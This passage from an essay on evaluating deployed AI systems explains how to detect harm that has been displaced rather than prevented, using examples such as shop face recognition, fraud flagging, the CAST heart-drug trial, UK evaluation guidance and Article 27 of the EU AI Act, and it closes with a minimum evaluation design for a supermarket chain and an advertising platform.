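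The chain could also put cameras in every shop in some towns. If thefts from its shops fell there, the thieves might have given up or moved to competitors' shops, so the chain would still need theft figures from those competitors. Every town could eventually get cameras, because a chain that installs them over several months can choose the order by lottery.

### Using an outcome the system does not produce

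Even a well-designed comparison gives the wrong answer if cameras change which thefts staff record. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using figures that someone else collects for another purpose. The study of Germany's law did this by using a charity's records of attacks.

A shop could also count its stock and work out the value of the goods that are neither sold nor still on the shelves. That figure includes thefts that nobody saw. It also includes breakages, pricing errors and theft by staff, so it is a poor measure of total shoplifting. But cameras at the door are unlikely to affect most of those other losses, so a change in the figure relative to distant shops would still be informative about shoplifting.

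Each deployment needs a different outcome, and none is perfect:

| Deployment | Possible outcome | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in shops | Stock losses; hospital records of assaults on shop staff | Theft by staff; hospitals see only the more serious injuries |
| Checks on scam adverts | Customers' scam losses across all banks | Victims who never tell their bank |
| Removal of harmful posts | An independent survey that covers several apps | Faulty memories |
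| Fraud alerts | Total losses by date of the scam, including payments that don't qualify for refunds | Late reports |
| Police cameras | A survey of victims across the city | Too few victims of rare crimes |
| Safer chatbot answers | Follow-up of users who agreed to take part | People in the worst trouble may not reply |

Liu and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers compared the model's warnings with patients' actual illnesses, they found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They could not have found the missed cases from the number of alerts alone. An alert doesn't move sepsis from one ward to another, but the same kind of check would help wherever a deployer relies on its system's own count.

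### Testing whether the symptom predicts the harm

Independent outcomes are often slow or expensive to collect, so deployers will keep watching the symptom measure in the meantime, but they can test whether it is a reliable substitute. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because they often want to know whether a drug works before enough patients have died or recovered. They call a substitute such as blood pressure or tumour size a surrogate endpoint.

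One well-known failure involved drugs for heart attack survivors. Survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors prescribed the drugs in the reasonable hope that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. The researchers first gave patients the drugs to see whose irregular beats were suppressed, then randomly assigned those patients to stay on a drug or take a placebo.

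Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. The usual explanation is that they could also trigger a different, fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, which counting irregular beats before the trial had not revealed.

Irregular heartbeats predicted death among patients who took no drug, but that correlation didn't show that suppressing them would prevent deaths. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the strict condition that a surrogate endpoint should capture a treatment's whole effect on the outcome that matters. Irregular heartbeats don't meet this condition if the drug that suppresses them can kill in another way.

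Face recognition could fail in the same way. If alerts lead guards to confront more people at the door, some of those people may hit the guards, so injuries could rise even as logged thefts fall. The fall in thefts might still look like good news for staff, because shops with more logged thefts may also have more injured staff.

An evaluator needs results from several places to test a symptom measure. A chain could estimate how much the cameras changed logged thefts, stock losses and injuries in each of 30 towns. If stock losses and injuries fell most in the towns where logged thefts fell most, the chain could reasonably rely on the log between full evaluations. If there was no such pattern, it should stop presenting the log as evidence of less harm. It would also need to repeat the test after a major change, such as a new watchlist policy or bonuses for managers whose logged thefts fall,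 because either could change how logged thefts relate to losses and injuries.

AI developers could do something similar with safety tests. They could release each update to randomly chosen users first, then check whether the updates that most reduced bad answers in tests also most improved those users' well-being. This would take many updates and users, but it would show whether the test score is a useful guide to harm.

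### What British and European rules ask for

The British guidance on evaluating AI would help a public body with much of this. It advises evaluators to start early, record the situation before launch, write down possible unintended effects, consider a randomised trial, and check whether results differ between groups of people. It also recommends repeating evaluations as a system changes. But it does not mention displacement or spillovers.

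Its definition of a comparison group in studies without random assignment comes close, since it requires a group similar to the treated one but "unaffected by the intervention", which would rule out the 50 comparison shops. But its explanation of the assumption behind difference-in-differences covers only common trends. The guidance also presents it as an advantage of digital systems that evaluators can easily randomise individuals instead of whole groups, and so need fewer participants. This works well if participants don't affect one another, but in the French trial, the lottery among individuals was the part that produced the misleading 2.5 points.

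An evaluator could go wrong by following one of the guidance's invented examples. In it, some officers check grant applications with an AI system that flags possible fraud, and others check them without it. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the AI system reject 10% and the others reject 5%, a difference of 1,000 applications. Applicants appeal at the same rate in both groups, and the same proportion of appeals succeed. According to the guidance, this suggests that the system caught more ineligible applications without rejecting more legitimate ones.

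Even if applicants overturn the same share of rejections with and without AI, more honest applicants may have had to appeal to get their money. If the share is 2% in both groups, applicants overturn 20 of the 1,000 rejections made without AI and 40 of the 2,000 made with it, so twice as many honest applicants would have had to appeal.

The example also leaves out what rejected fraudsters do next. Some might apply again with new photographs, and their applications might reach officers who don't have the AI system. Those officers would then face more fraud, and the total paid to fraudsters might hardly change. A footnote suggests a better measure, in which a separate team checks afterwards which applications were really eligible. If the team compared all the department's payments to ineligible applicants with the total from before the system was introduced, it could also detect this displacement.

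Britain's general evaluation manual now covers displacement, but it does so under place-based programmes, where an evaluator of AI might not look. The UK government defines these programmes as groups of complementary projects with a common aim for one place, and the considerations it added for them in May 2026 include spillovers and displacement. The manual's new advice on AI is for evaluators who use AI in their own work, and covers matters such as transparency and human oversight. Someone evaluating cameras as part of a town's crime programme might well find the advice on displacement, but someone evaluating a national system against benefit fraud probably wouldn't, even though fraudsters can switch from one benefit to another.

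These are also guides for government. Nothing in them obliges a supermarket or a social media company to evaluate anything.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use many types of high-risk AI system. The assessment is more a prediction of harm than a measurement of it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's credit or price their life or health insurance. These deployers must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must update the assessment if these details change.

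A conscientious deployer could include in its assessment the people to whom harm might move, but Article 27 doesn't require it to measure afterwards whether anyone was harmed. Other parts of the Act require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems perform after sale, and deployers to monitor their operation and report serious incidents. This monitoring would be more likely to reveal a camera that misidentifies people than one that identifies them correctly but drives thieves to a neighbouring property.

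Article 27 would also not cover most of the commercial cases. An ordinary supermarket is neither a public body nor a provider of public services, and the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. To close the gap, a regulator could require large deployers to compare their prediction with what happened a year later and publish the result.

### What these methods can miss

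An evaluator may never find harm that has moved a long way or changed completely, such as when a burglar takes up online fraud. Interviews with offenders can reveal such changes, although those who agree to talk may not be typical.

Displacement is also hard to distinguish from chance. In the three-zone example, nearby thefts rose from 300 to 350 a month. If thefts happen independently of one another, two monthly counts of this size typically differ by about 25 through chance alone, so a rise of 50 is only just convincing. If the same 50 extra thefts were spread over a zone that normally has 3,000 a month, the typical chance difference would be nearly 80, and an evaluation could not detect the increase.

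More months of data make displacement easier to detect. With a year of figures on each side, the extra thefts would add up to 600, compared with chance variation of about 90 in the smaller zone and 270 in the larger one. Real thefts come in bursts, because one gang may hit ten shops in a week, so an evaluator should expect to need even more data. An evaluator who reports "no evidence of displacement" should therefore also state the smallest displacement the study could have detected.

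Competitors hold some of the most useful figures and may not want to share them. A supermarket might fear that disclosing its losses would embarrass it or help a rival. A trade body, a university or the police could collect monthly figures from every shop in an area and publish only the combined total. This would also protect privacy, because nobody would need to track a named person from shop to shop. The totals couldn't prove that the same thieves had moved, but an evaluator could compare them with totals from distant towns.

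Evaluators also have to decide how widely to look for harm. In the French trial by Crepon and colleagues, graduates may also have competed with job seekers who weren't eligible for the programme. If the programme made it harder for those people to find work, the trial's main comparisons would not have shown it. In their 2012 slides, the researchers asked whether they had chosen the right labour market.

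No single boundary is correct for every evaluation, but a deployer's reach is a sensible place to start. A shop can reasonably limit its evaluation to the area a thief could easily travel to. A platform whose own software sends adverts from one country to another should include every country it serves.

Cost is a weaker excuse for large deployers than for small ones. Measuring three zones may require little more than the figures that shops and police already keep, and HM Treasury notes that planning an evaluation early can reduce the cost of collecting data. Randomising the order of installation mainly requires patience. A chain installing cameras in 200 shops can do this, though the owner of a single corner shop can't and shouldn't have to.

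Impact evaluations may be neglected partly because researchers get little credit for them. Wilder and Zhou argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) that researchers who build AI for charities and public bodies often stop at deployment, and that their field doesn't always demand rigorous evidence of what a deployment achieved. Commercial deployers have a stronger reason to stop there, because a careful evaluation might show that a reported 46% reduction was much smaller.

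### A minimum design

A large supermarket chain or platform could cover the main risks with a fairly modest evaluation:

| Step | Supermarket chain | Platform that starts to verify advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| List | Publish the shops, methods, goods and groups of people to watch | Publish the countries, types of scam and groups of users to watch |
| Record the starting point | Collect a year of thefts, stock losses and staff injuries, including totals from neighbouring shops | Have reviewers check a random sample of advert views in every country |
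| Stagger the launch | Choose by lottery which towns go first, and equip only half the shops in some of them | Choose by lottery which groups of countries go first |
| Compare three zones | Shops with cameras; all shops within easy reach; similar towns without cameras | Countries with verification; countries that the same advertisers also target; countries they don't |
| Use an independent outcome | Stock counts, and injuries recorded by someone outside the security team | Customers' scam losses according to their banks |
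| Report the total | Thefts prevented minus thefts displaced, with the margin of error | Scam views and losses across all countries, with the margin of error |

A platform could do better than the table suggests by tracing blocked adverts across borders, as Meta's staff did after Taiwan introduced verification. A chain has to persuade other shops to take part, and might, for example, offer to share the results or help with guards if thefts rise there.

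The deployer should also decide in advance how it will act on the results. For example, a retail chain might promise that if more than half of the thefts it prevents move to nearby shops, it will help pay for security in those shops or put more money into drug treatment before it buys more cameras.

If the chain can manage only one extra step, it should collect theft figures from neighbouring shops before it switches the cameras on. It can analyse them later, but a small shop that didn't record its thefts at the time can't reconstruct them months afterwards.
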